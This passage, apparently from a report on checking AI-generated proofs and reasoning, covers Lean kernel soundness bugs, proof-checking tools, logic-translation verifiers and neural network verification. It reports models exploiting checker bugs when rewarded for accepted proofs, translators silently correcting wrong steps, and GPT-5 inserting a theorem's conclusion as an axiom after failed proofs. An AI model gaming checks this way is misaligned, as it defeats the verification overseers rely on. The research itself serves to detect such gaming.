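A certificate also depends on the trusted base, which is everything that has to work correctly for the certificate to be reliable. The kernel is the most important part. If a kernel accepts a proof of one contradiction, it can be made to accept a proof of anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. Researchers who look for kernel bugs therefore try to prove the statement "False".

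In March 2026 a search with Claude found seven proofs of falsehood in Rocq, an older proof assistant, and none in Lean's official kernel. That changed on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and the list of axioms the disproof used showed nothing unusual.

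The disproof was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a missing check in how the kernel handles one kind of definition. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported the bug, and the Lean developers posted a fix an hour later. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it implements. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger the bug, because an earlier stage catches the faulty definition. The disproof used a metaprogram, code that runs while Lean builds a proof, to pass the definition directly to the kernel.

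If the kernel has a bug, how far an accepted proof can be trusted depends partly on who or what wrote it. An honest mathematician's mistaken proof could exploit the bug only by accident, so the kernel would almost always still reject it. But training that rewards a model for any accepted proof can lead the model to exploit the bug. Lean's reference manual therefore distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones, and it classifies "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" as malicious. This classification is about which precautions to take and doesn't imply that the models intend to deceive anyone. In the Collatz case, a person published the false proof and other people exposed it within three days.

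Models have also become good at finding such bugs for the people who fix them. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a different kernel bug. According to the release notes of 14 September, the Lean developers had closed three more ways to prove False, all reported by Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who had used the company's internal models. They also added checks to the kernel as a precaution. In a comment about the Collatz bug, de Moura wrote that "this is going to keep happening" (quoted in Brossard's 2026 security advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

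The bugs are a reason to recheck important proofs on a repaired kernel, which people can do without the original author's help. Rechecking matters most where a proof serves as evidence of safety. Brossard points out that the highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires mathematical proof that a product matches its specification. He argues that any such proof made with Lean would need checking again. All three September bugs needed deliberately constructed input, and their discoverers were looking for holes in the kernel, so the bugs don't suggest that ordinary Lean proofs are often wrong.

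### What the additional checks catch

Lean users can choose from several checks of increasing strength. The table shows what each one adds and what the user still has to trust.

| Check | What it catches | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks in the editor | Errors and gaps in the theorem's own proof | The statement, the imported libraries, any added axioms, the kernel |
| Axiom listing | Gaps in earlier results that the proof relies on; added axioms | The statement, the honesty of the libraries, the kernel |
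| Replaying stored proofs through the kernel | Theorems that bypassed the kernel | The statement, the stored files, the kernel |
| Comparison with a reference statement | A proof of a different statement; code that tampers with the check | The reference statement, the comparison tool, its sandbox, the kernel |
| A second kernel | Bugs that only one kernel has | The statement, and that no flaw gets past both kernels |

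Axiom listing matters because Lean lets users leave a gap in a proof and mark it with the word "sorry". If a theorem relies on an earlier result with such a gap, the editor still shows tick marks next to the theorem, but the listing includes the gap as an extra axiom. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a bogus proof that the listing also exposed. The company had found a text-handling function in Lean whose compiled version gave a different result from its logical definition. Because Lean allows proofs to use compiled results, the company could derive a contradiction, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The editor showed tick marks, but the listing contained a fourth axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiler. The kernel had no bug in this case.

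The Collatz disproof passed the axiom listing, so catching it required a different kind of check. Comparison tools guard against authors who might tamper with the statement or the checking process. Lean's *Comparator* page explains that the user writes the intended statement in a trusted file and the author supplies a proof in another. The tool builds the proof in a sandbox, exports it, and then confirms outside the sandbox that both files use the same statement with the same definitions, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. This procedure protected users against the bug that Hulin found, which works only if the malicious code runs in the same process as the kernel, but not against the Collatz bug. In that case, the exported proof still contained the faulty definition, which the kernel still failed to check.

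Comparison also can't establish whether the reference statement is the right one to prove. Suppose a user wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. The trusted file leaves a blank for the answer and requires a proof that the hypothesis is true if and only if the answer is true. The author could fill the blank with the Riemann hypothesis itself and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. This would pass every check without showing whether the hypothesis is true. The developers warn that questions with such blanks always need a further check, possibly by a person.

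Checking a proof with a second kernel protects against bugs in the first. Slides from the Lean project (2026) mention several independent kernels, including nanoda, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Carneiro (2024) reports in *Lean4Lean* that lean4lean can check all of Mathlib, taking only 20% to 50% longer than the official kernel. Because lean4lean is written in Lean, people can also use Lean to prove that parts of it work as intended.

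As with the panels of judges in the previous section, a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its treatment of the relevant definitions was copied from the official kernel. Nanoda didn't have that bug, but a week-old version accepted the disproof, which used another bug at the same spot. Jeremy Chen had already reported this second bug, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the first became known. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report.

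Brossard concludes that checking with an independent kernel was not enough against this flaw. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it. Both have the facts right, and the practical lesson is to keep both kernels current. Similarly, nanoda rejected the false proofs based on one of the three September bugs but accepted the false proof based on another. Lean4lean is believed to reject that proof. The third bug was in Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean programs run, and it did not affect kernels that don't use the runtime.

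### The software beneath a verified program

Proof assistants can also check software, in which case the trusted base includes everything the program needs to run. Lean-zip is a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than 1 gigabyte returns the original data. The theorem covers all possible inputs below that size, of which ordinary tests could cover only a tiny fraction.

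The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. Its author removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then gave Claude tools for fuzzing. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. More than 105 million runs uncovered no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, and Claude called it "one of the most memory-safe codebases I've analyzed."

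The runs did uncover two bugs outside the proofs. One was in lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covered. A tiny file labeled as containing an enormous amount of data could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, where a request for an extremely large block of memory could produce a very small one, and the program would then write past its end. This bug affected every version of Lean up to that time, and so potentially any program that relied on the same part of the runtime.

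According to a participant in a Lean community (2020) discussion, the philosopher James Fetzer argued that people can verify algorithms but not programs. The runtime bug fits this distinction, since the proof was about an algorithm and the overflow happened in the software that ran it. But the distinction doesn't explain why fuzzing found no memory errors in the verified code, when such errors have plagued compression software for decades.

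The theorem also leaves out much of what people want from a compression program. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both returned their input unchanged would satisfy the statement about recovering the original data. Excluding them requires proving further properties or measuring the size of the output. Lean-zip's developers have proved other properties of the compression format, but speed and memory use still have to be measured.

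*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how AI agents repeatedly rewrote the compression library lean-zip to make it faster, while Lean rechecked the proof after each change. The agents could try risky optimisations because a change that broke the guarantee would fail the check. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 megabytes of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust program took 5.77 seconds, although other libraries were faster still.

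### Does a certificate justify belief?

In 1979, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read, discuss and simplify the proof and use the result in their own work. They thought formal proofs about programs were so long and tedious that nobody would read them, so even a flawless check would not earn them this kind of trust.

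Their description fits the Fermat proof well, since hardly anyone will ever read its 13 million lines. But the social process continues, and much of it now concerns the kernel, the libraries and the statements. After the Collatz disproof, several people examined a few lines of kernel code, and the repair benefits every later proof that uses the kernel. The argument is stronger for AI-generated definitions that nobody has read, such as those of the sporadic groups.

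The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko raised a related objection in the same year, after Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. He argued that no mathematician had seen the whole proof, so belief in it depended partly on an experiment with a machine. Tanswell and Berg review this debate and give the main replies in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. Traditional proofs rely on people calculating correctly, and people are worse at routine calculation than computers. Anyone who is still worried can run the program on another machine or formalize the proof, so, as Buzzard has said, people can choose how cautious to be.

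Tanswell and Berg argue that language models create a new difficulty because they learn concepts from limited examples. A model might apply a rule that agrees with addition on every sum anyone has tested and differs on the next one. Having people check its proofs doesn't solve the problem, because people are bad at staying alert for rare errors, and the errors get harder to spot as the model improves. Tanswell and Berg don't think a proof assistant solves it either. If a model translates the proof into a formal language, it might produce a version that is trivially valid, circular or dependent on extra axioms, and that would pass the check without supporting the original theorem.

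The methods described above deal with much of this. An axiom listing reveals extra axioms, building the whole proof as one project rules out circularity, and comparison with a reference statement reveals a substituted theorem. If a person has written the statement, a model's odd concepts can't affect what has been proved. Even if the agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had completely misunderstood Ribet's theorem, the final statement would still follow from the axioms. Tanswell and Berg quote the computer scientist Talia Ringer making this point, also on the condition that people have already stated the theorem. Tanswell and Berg's objection still applies when a model also writes the definitions that give the statement its meaning.

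Tanswell and Berg also argue that reliability isn't what makes a justification mathematical. This argument would apply even to a model that was almost never wrong. They compare relying on a language model's output to using the Miller–Rabin test, which can show that a number is prime with an arbitrarily small chance of error. Mathematicians use the test but don't count a pass as a proof. Tanswell and Berg compare a proof assistant's acceptance of a proof translated by a model to the computer check of the four-colour theorem. People trust it because an error is unlikely, but in their view that still falls short of mathematical justification.

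A kernel's check leaves narrower doubt than a model's output does. A language model can be wrong when nothing has malfunctioned, just as the Miller–Rabin primality test can pass a composite number even when the computer and the program work perfectly. If the kernel is sound and people have confirmed that the formal statement is the right one, only an equipment failure could make the result wrong. Readers of a traditional proof have the same kind of doubt about their own attention. If mathematical justification requires a person to follow every step, a Lean certificate doesn't provide it, but neither did the original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which ran to thousands of pages, too many for any individual to take in.

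Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, makes a more modest criticism in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). He believes theorems that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he won't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them himself. He thinks Lean automates the work of a sceptic who accepts nothing unless forced to, but mathematicians also need to be sceptics themselves, because they come to understand a subject by questioning their own mental pictures.

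Friedman's criticism is only partly right about evidence. An ordinary authority asks to be believed, whereas anyone with enough computing power can rerun a Lean proof, and anyone with enough skill can write another kernel to check it. Rerunning the Fermat proof takes a computer with 500 gigabytes of memory, which few people have, so most will rely on others who have rerun it. The criticism is right about understanding, and Anthropic agrees that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation that people can follow. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, seven experts in formalization (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) take a similar position. They support a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warn that rushing it and doing it badly would probably cause "lasting damage".

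## Checking reasoning written in ordinary language

Many questions people ask language models are harder to state exactly than a theorem, such as whether a contract permits a disclosure or whether someone qualifies for a benefit. The model often answers with a chain of thought in ordinary language. Several research groups have built systems that translate this reasoning into logic, one step at a time, so that a solver can check it. The translation is the weak point, because a language model writes the formulas and often supplies the premises too.

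### How a solver checks a written argument

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VERICOT*, describe a typical system. VeriCoT splits a chain of thought into steps and handles them in order:

1. A language model translates the step into a formula. If the vocabulary lacks a symbol it needs, such as one for a person's age, the model adds the symbol and tries again, up to three times.
2. A solver tests whether the formula contradicts what the argument has established so far. If it does, the system reports a contradiction.
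3. If there is no contradiction, the solver tests whether the formula follows from what the argument has established. It looks for a situation in which all the earlier statements are true and the new one is false. If no such situation exists, the step passes.
4. If the step doesn't follow, a language model looks for missing premises in the question, the source document or common sense, and translates those too. The solver discards any premise that contradicts the earlier statements and tests the step again.
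5. If the step still doesn't follow, the system reports it as ungrounded. If the model can't express the step in logic at all, the system reports it as untranslatable.
6. The model can then use these reports to rewrite its argument, or the system can withhold the answer.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether a person named Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. Under the rule in the source document, a child qualifies if they are under 21 and live with a parent.

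| Step in the chain of thought | Formula | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. | birthYear(Charlie) = 2005; LivesWith(Charlie, Bob); Parent(Bob, Charlie) | The question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. | age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18 | Common sense: age is at most the current year minus the birth year |
| A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. | For every *x*, if age(*x*, 2023) ≤ 18 and *x* lives with a parent, then Qualifies(*x*) | The document's rule, which covers everyone under 21 |
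| Charlie qualifies. | Qualifies(Charlie) | The earlier steps |

All four steps pass. The certificate covers the written argument, whether or not those steps produced the model's answer.

Feng and colleagues say the solver would have found a contradiction if the second step had put Charlie's age at "at most 15", but the formulas they give don't produce one. The common-sense premise only requires him to be at most 18, and a 14-year-old satisfies both statements. The solver would instead find that the step doesn't follow, and the system would then prompt a language model for a premise to support it. If the model invented one, such as "Charlie is 14", the solver wouldn't discard it. VeriCoT has an optional safeguard against this, in which another language model judges whether each premise is acceptable.

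### A certified wrong answer

Suppose instead that Charlie lives with his aunt, and that the model translates the "and" in the document's rule as "or", so that anyone who is under 21 or lives with a parent qualifies. Charlie is at most 18, so the solver correctly derives that he qualifies, and the system certifies the answer. But the derivation starts from a rule that isn't in the document, so the answer is wrong if the document's rule is the only way to qualify for benefits.

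Longer arguments give more opportunities for such mistakes. Suppose a model translates each step accurately with probability 0.95, and the errors are independent. The probability that all steps of a five-step argument survive is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.77

so nearly one argument in four contains a mistranslation. Premises count too. Charlie's argument has four steps and two added premises, and six accurate translations have a probability of only 0.74. To get five steps right 95% of the time, the model would have to translate each one accurately about 99% of the time. Some mistranslations make a sound step fail the check, which costs a correct answer but doesn't certify a wrong one.

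### VeriCoT's results

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on three sets of questions. ProofWriter has small puzzles made of facts and rules, BioASQ has biomedical questions with research abstracts, and SARA has questions about tax law. The last two columns give the results after the model revised the arguments that failed.

| Questions | All answers: right | Arguments accepted | Accepted: right | Accepted after revision | Accepted after revision: right |
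|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 75.8% | 45.2% | 94.1% | 60.1% | 90.1% |
| BioASQ | 81.4% | 25.3% | 84.3% | 33.4% | 86.3% |
| SARA | 80.0% | 15.2% | 87.0% | 25.2% | 85.5% |

VeriCoT's acceptance of an argument is a strong sign of a right answer on the puzzles, where the facts and rules are explicit. On the biomedical questions, acceptance raises the chance of a right answer by only three percentage points. In tax law, VeriCoT accepted fewer than one argument in six, and 13% of the accepted arguments had a wrong answer.

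Revision helped more arguments pass the solver's check, but it barely changed how many answers were right. Overall accuracy rose by 0.6 points on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA, and fell by 1.7 on ProofWriter.

VeriCoT has to search for missing premises because people and models leave so much unstated. Without this search, it accepted only 0.6% to 3.3% of arguments. But the search also lets a model supply any premise a step needs, and in tax law the judging model found only 83.9% of the common-sense premises acceptable. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that VeriCoT can prove only that the formal version of an argument follows from the formal premises, not that the premises or the original argument are correct.

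### Separate checks on premises and derivations

In *CPUNeSy*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to control which premises reach the solver. The model proposes facts and if-then rules, and the system admits each one as a premise only if a source check finds that the original text supports it. A separate derivation check then confirms that every inference follows from the admitted premises and that the chain of inferences stays within a set length. The model also translates each question more than once, and the system abstains if the translations lead to different answers.

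The model also may not assert any fact of a kind that appears as the conclusion of a rule, which stops it from assuming what it is supposed to prove. In the benefits example, it could assert Charlie's birth year but not that he qualifies, so the only way to reach "Charlie qualifies" is to apply the rule. Li and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the model writes, but the model can still assert the wrong birth year.

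Their main theorem assumes that the source check never admits an unsupported premise and that the derivation check never accepts an invalid inference. It then guarantees three things:

- Every stored premise has a record of its support that others can recheck.
- Every answer the system gives follows from the premises it holds, within the length limit.
- Deleting a premise also deletes every stored conclusion that depended on it.

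The assumption about derivations is realistic, because the system uses a simple logic that a program can check completely. Li and colleagues say they have not established that the assumption about sources holds in their experiments with natural language. For questions about contracts, another language model does the source check, and it may misread the contract in the same way as the first. For medical calculations, the check covers only whether a value has the right type and units, so a blood pressure reading copied from the wrong visit would pass.

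The experiments separate the effect of the solver from the effect of the checks. One test has 240 legal questions that require applying two to four rules in sequence. In some of them, an intermediate link is missing, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The best method without a solver, which gave the model the relevant rules to read, answered 87.9% of the questions correctly. Accuracy was 98.8% with a solver but no certification, and 97.1% with the additional checks, a difference that is not statistically significant. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from having a solver carry out the derivation.

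The checks mainly changed which questions the system answered. With them, it answered 233 of the 240 legal questions, all correctly. By Li and colleagues' count, the checks removed two wrong answers, added six abstentions and used about 145,000 more tokens. Even ignoring the extra tokens, this is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than three times as bad as no answer. In these runs, only a prompt instruction restricted what the model could assert. Li and colleagues later tested an enforced version by replaying the recorded outputs.

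Li and colleagues measured the effect of adding the source check on a set of questions about confidentiality agreements, keeping the translations fixed. With the model DeepSeek, 252 wrong answers had passed a test that required two translations to agree. The source check withheld 63 of them, along with 51 right answers. With another model, Seed, it withheld more right answers (14) than wrong ones (8 of 128).

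After all the checks, about one answer in eight was still wrong with Seed and one in nine with DeepSeek. On medical calculations, the answers the system gave were right 92.9% of the time with Seed and 95.2% with DeepSeek, but it left 22% and 33% of questions unanswered. When it passed those questions to the same model without certification, accuracy across all the medical questions rose to about 90% for both. Li and colleagues advise that applications show users which answers the system checked and which came from this fallback.

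They also state that their certificates cover only whether a conclusion follows from the admitted premises. They rely on the source check to establish whether those premises match the source. They did not analyse which conditions favour their method until after the experiments, and they leave testing those conditions on new data to future work.

### Why voting can fail

Like a panel of judges that make the same mistakes, a majority vote among several translations can't correct a phrase that the model misreads in the same way each time. Li and colleagues make this precise for *k* translations. Suppose that on a share *β* of questions, each translation leads to the same wrong answer with probability at least 1 − *σ*, where *σ* is less than ½. On the remaining questions, each translation leads to the right answer with probability at least ½ + *δ*. If the translations are otherwise independent,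 the probability that the majority gives a wrong answer satisfies

*β*(1 − e^(−2*k*(½ − *σ*)²)) ≤ err(*k*) ≤ *β* + e^(−2*kδ*²)

As *k* grows, both exponential terms shrink towards zero and the error rate approaches *β*. For example, suppose that 5% of questions contain a phrase the model misreads nine times out of ten, and that it translates the others correctly nine times out of ten. If each question has two possible answers, a single translation gives a wrong answer 14% of the time. A majority vote of three translations reduces this to 7.5% and a vote of nine to 5.1%, but adding more votes never reduces it below 5%.

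Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they ran the legal questions with five models. They compared the full system with the better of two methods that don't use a solver. The full system improved accuracy for two models whose errors looked random, and made no difference for a third. It lowered accuracy by 7.9 points for both DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B, whose errors tended to recur across translations. Li and colleagues caution that two translations per question are too few to show whether the errors are independent.

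### Translators that correct mistakes

To check a chain of thought, a translator has to preserve its errors. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, tested whether translators into Lean do this. They distinguish three ways in which a translation can go wrong:

- Error induction turns a correct step into a false formal statement.
- Silent correction turns an incorrect step into a true formal statement.
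- Semantic drift changes the meaning in some other way. An extreme case would be a translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every correct step and "0 = 1" for every incorrect one.

The benchmark starts with 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that people had checked. GPT-5.2 altered each step slightly to make it wrong. Each translator then formalized both versions, and an automated prover tried to prove or refute the translations. The translator has introduced an error if the prover refutes its translation of a correct step, and has silently corrected one if the prover proves its translation of an altered step. This procedure doesn't need a human translation for comparison, but it depends on the altered steps being wrong. A panel of language models judged that 97.8% of them were, and people who examined a sample of 219 agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9%.

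One step concerned a number *x* with 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changed the correct result, 45, to 51. The translator Kimina declared *x* to be a real number when it formalized the original step, but a natural number when it formalized the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became a provable theorem.

All four specialised translators silently corrected many errors. Goedel, the best of them at translating correct steps, had the highest rate of silent correction on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training translators to produce correct Lean. Silent correction can help someone formalising a textbook with a misprint, but in a checker it lets a wrong step pass in its corrected form. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini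 3.1 Pro, silently corrected errors less often than the specialised translators.

The test gives only a lower bound on how many translations are inaccurate. It can't detect semantic drift, where the translation changes what a step means, so even a translator with a perfect score could be making this error. It may also miss errors when the prover fails to settle a statement.

### Translations that make a proof work

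A model that writes both the translation and the proof could alter the translation to make the proof succeed. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, call this formalization gaming. They define it as an inaccurate translation that allows a proof that an accurate one would not, whether or not the model intended this.

Kim and colleagues gave 303 English logic problems (203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval) to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and then prove or disprove the conclusion. In one version, the models chose which answer to prove. In another, the researchers told them which answer to prove but allowed them to report failure. A third version added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The researchers ran the last two versions in both directions, asking for a proof that the conclusion was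 true and a proof that it was false, because a model that proves both must have changed its translation or started from contradictory premises.

The models rarely took the opportunity. Between 87% and 99% of their Lean files compiled, and when they were free to choose, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" answers were right. Kim and colleagues used another model to classify 124 wrong answers from all three versions, and it labeled the translation accurate in 95. It labeled the translation inaccurate in 34.7% of the wrong answers given with the hint and 16.0% of those given without it. When a model proved both directions on FOLIO, the cause was often a flaw in the problem itself. For example, one problem's premises included both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't.

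Kim and colleagues then split the work into two stages, in which the model first wrote the translation and then had to prove the theorem without changing the axioms. This should make gaming harder, but GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. For most of the affected problems, GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, and runs with added axioms took more attempts on average, which suggests that GPT-5 added them after a proof had failed. A simple program can detect added axioms by comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage.

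DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the axioms in the second stage, but some of its translations were already wrong. One problem had the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and the conclusion that it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs another premise connecting Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise accurately, failed to find a proof, added the conclusion as an axiom and then answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as "won the most medals at the last Olympics", which is the conclusion. Its reasoning text already contained the observation that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The proof compiled, the answer "true" matched the answer key, and the judging model did not flag the error.

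The finding that gaming is rare depends on a judge that misses some cases. When Kim and colleagues checked 50 of its verdicts by hand, they found six in which it had missed an error. They also tested only two models, both from 2025.

### Predicting which translations are wrong

A model sometimes translates the same sentence into logic differently from run to run, which is a warning that a translation may be wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a model translated the premise "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" as a statement about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

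Ganguly et al. developed another way to measure this kind of uncertainty because the spread of token probabilities had failed to identify errors. They described the models' formulas with a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules for building formulas in which each rule has a probability. The more the structure of a model's formulas varies, the more evenly the probability is spread across the rules. On logic tasks, this spread predicted errors well, scoring above 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of right from wrong.

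Other tasks needed other signals. Ganguly et al. combined several signals and withheld the few results that seemed doubtful, which reduced errors by between 14% and 100%, though at the low end most errors remained. Like voting, such methods also have difficulty detecting a misreading that the model repeats every time, because its outputs all agree.

### Explanations of computer code

Programmers also ask language models to explain code. In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) had a model turn these explanations into formal claims, such as where a variable gets its value and where the program uses it. A logic program then tested whether the claims supported the conclusion.

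In the first test, the model explained 20 known bugs in which a program used a variable before giving it a value. It explained each bug five times, and people judged 88 of the 100 explanations valid. The checker confirmed only 18 of those, mainly because the model had left out some of the formal claims. When Sistla and colleagues ran the extraction five times and combined the results, the checker confirmed 36, including at least one explanation for 13 of the 20 bugs. It confirmed none of the explanations that people had judged invalid.

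In the second test, the model judged whether two pieces of code were equivalent. In one pair, the first version of a loop read a character and then tested whether its position was within the text, while the second version did the test first. If the starting position is beyond the end of the text, only the first version reads memory it shouldn't. The model called the two equivalent, and the checker caught the mistake. Over 20 pairs, the checker caught 6 of the model's 8 wrong judgments but also rejected 3 right ones.

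In all six mistakes the checker caught, the model had called different programs equivalent. The checker accepted only three pairs as equivalent, all correctly, and rejected five other pairs that were also equivalent. A checker that rejected every pair would have caught the same six mistakes, so the three correct acceptances are the useful additional result.

A complete check would establish that the code supports the claims and that the claims support the conclusion. Sistla and colleagues checked only whether the claims support the conclusion, and left checking the claims against the code to future work. That remaining step is easier for code than for the contracts Li and colleagues work with, because existing analysis tools can extract many facts directly from code.

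### Auditing without translation

Another approach keeps the argument in ordinary language but makes every change visible. *Theoria* (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026) describes a system in which a model rewrites a solution as a series of states, each listing what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next must be justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Language models then judge whether each justification accounts for the whole change.

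Theoria's format is designed to expose hidden premises. Suppose a solution goes from *x*² = 3*x* to *x* = 3. That step divides by *x*, which is allowed only if *x* isn't zero, and a reader of ordinary prose might miss that assumption. The format requires "*x* is not zero" to appear as a separate entry with its own justification, and a judge should reject the entry if the problem doesn't provide one.

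Saldivar and Slivinski predicted that the format would help judges catch hidden premises and invented citations, but not arithmetic errors or misapplied theorems, which are just as visible in prose. They tested this on 95 proofs with deliberate errors. Judges using the format caught 94.7% of the errors, compared with 83.2% for judges who assessed each proof as a whole. For hidden premises the figures were 90.6% and 62.5%, and for invented citations 100% and 90%. The two methods performed equally well on the other kinds of error, as predicted.

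Theoria certified answers to 105 of 185 difficult expert questions, and 91.4% of those answers were right. Judges who assessed whole solutions were about as accurate when they accepted a similar number of answers, but they made mistakes on different problems, so the two methods could complement each other. People can inspect and dispute Theoria's certificate, but it lacks a proof kernel's guarantee of soundness. For example, if "at most" in the problem becomes "at least" in the first state, every later step can still pass.

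### Training with a solver's feedback

Developers can also use solvers to train models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* reports that formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains of thought with correct final answers, and 52.4% in those with wrong answers. Some of these steps may have been correct but mistranslated, since a language model wrote the formal versions.

The researchers trained models to alternate between ordinary language and short programs, using each program's output in their next steps. A model with 7 billion parameters scored an average of 51.9% on six tests of mathematics, logic and general reasoning. A model trained on the same data without the formal parts scored 37.0%. The strongest competing model of that size, which had learned to calculate by writing code, scored 49.4%.

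The training doesn't require every step to be valid. The "logical correctness" part of the reward depends on whether the final answer matches the answer key, with a small adjustment for length. The rest depends on things such as format and the number of programs the model runs. The researchers originally required a verdict of "proved" or "disproved" after each logical step, but they dropped this because models began using the solver to confirm sums instead of calculating them, which made the models worse at mathematics.

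Feng and colleagues used VeriCoT to select training examples. They trained a small model on arguments written by Claude, chosen either at random or from those that had passed VeriCoT's check. Training on arguments that had passed, rather than on a random selection, raised accuracy from 47.3% to 51.1% on ProofWriter and from 78.5% to 79.7% on BioASQ. After this training, the small model's own arguments passed the check only 23% of the time on either dataset, and more than one in seven of those that passed still had a wrong answer.

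## What can be proved about a trained network

The checks described so far test one answer or argument at a time, and every new output needs a new check. A proof about the network itself can cover many outputs at once, including some that nobody has seen yet. It establishes a network property, which has the form

for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) satisfies *φ*

Here *f* is the function the trained network computes, *X* is a set of inputs, and *φ* is a condition on the output. In the addition example, *X* contained 10,000 pairs of numbers, so a program could try them all. Most useful sets are far too large for that, and many are infinite.

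### Properties that people can state

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the total. Most work on verification concerns networks whose activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0.

Testing can miss large errors even in a tiny network. Bollig's lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) give the weights of a network with two inputs and three ReLUs. It turns (3, 2) into 3.049, (4, 9) into 9.026 and (4, 93) into 92.79, so it seems to return roughly the larger of the two numbers. But when the last pair is reversed to (93, 4), it returns 96.55. The statement "the output is within 0.3 of the larger input, for all inputs from 0 to 100" is therefore false, although it holds for the first three pairs.

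A property has to be stated precisely before anyone can prove it. Nobody can write down exactly which arrangements of pixels show a dog, and as Bollig points out, anyone who could would probably not need the network. Researchers therefore prove other properties, most often local robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the label. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this property for an image *x*₀ to which the network gives the label *i*₀. The set *X* contains every image whose pixel values all lie within *ε* of those in *x*₀, and the condition *φ* is that the network's score for *i*₀ is higher than its score for any other label. The network is locally robust at *x*₀ if *φ* holds for every image in *X*.

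### A network small enough to verify by hand

The following network has one input and two ReLUs:

*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 0.5)

Let *X* be the numbers from 0 to 1, and let the property be *y* ≥ −0.1. The property is true, because *y* rises from 0 to 0.5 as *x* goes from 0 to 0.5, and then stays at 0.5. The methods below also work on networks that are too large to plot.

Constraint solving searches for a counterexample, which here is an *x* from 0 to 1 with *y* < −0.1. Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0. Once the solver picks one of these options for each ReLU, only linear equations and inequalities remain, which standard methods can solve. In this network, the first ReLU always outputs *x*. If *x* is at least 0.5, the second outputs *x* − 0.5, so *y* = 0.5. If *x* is less than 0.5, the second outputs 0, so *y* = *x*, which is at least 0. Neither case contains a counterexample,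 so the property holds. This method always gives an answer eventually, but each additional ReLU can double the number of cases. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Bound propagation avoids checking each case separately by carrying a range of possible values through the network. The first row of the table shows this for all of *X*.

| Range of *x* | ReLU(*x*) | ReLU(*x* − 0.5) | Bounds on *y* |
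|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
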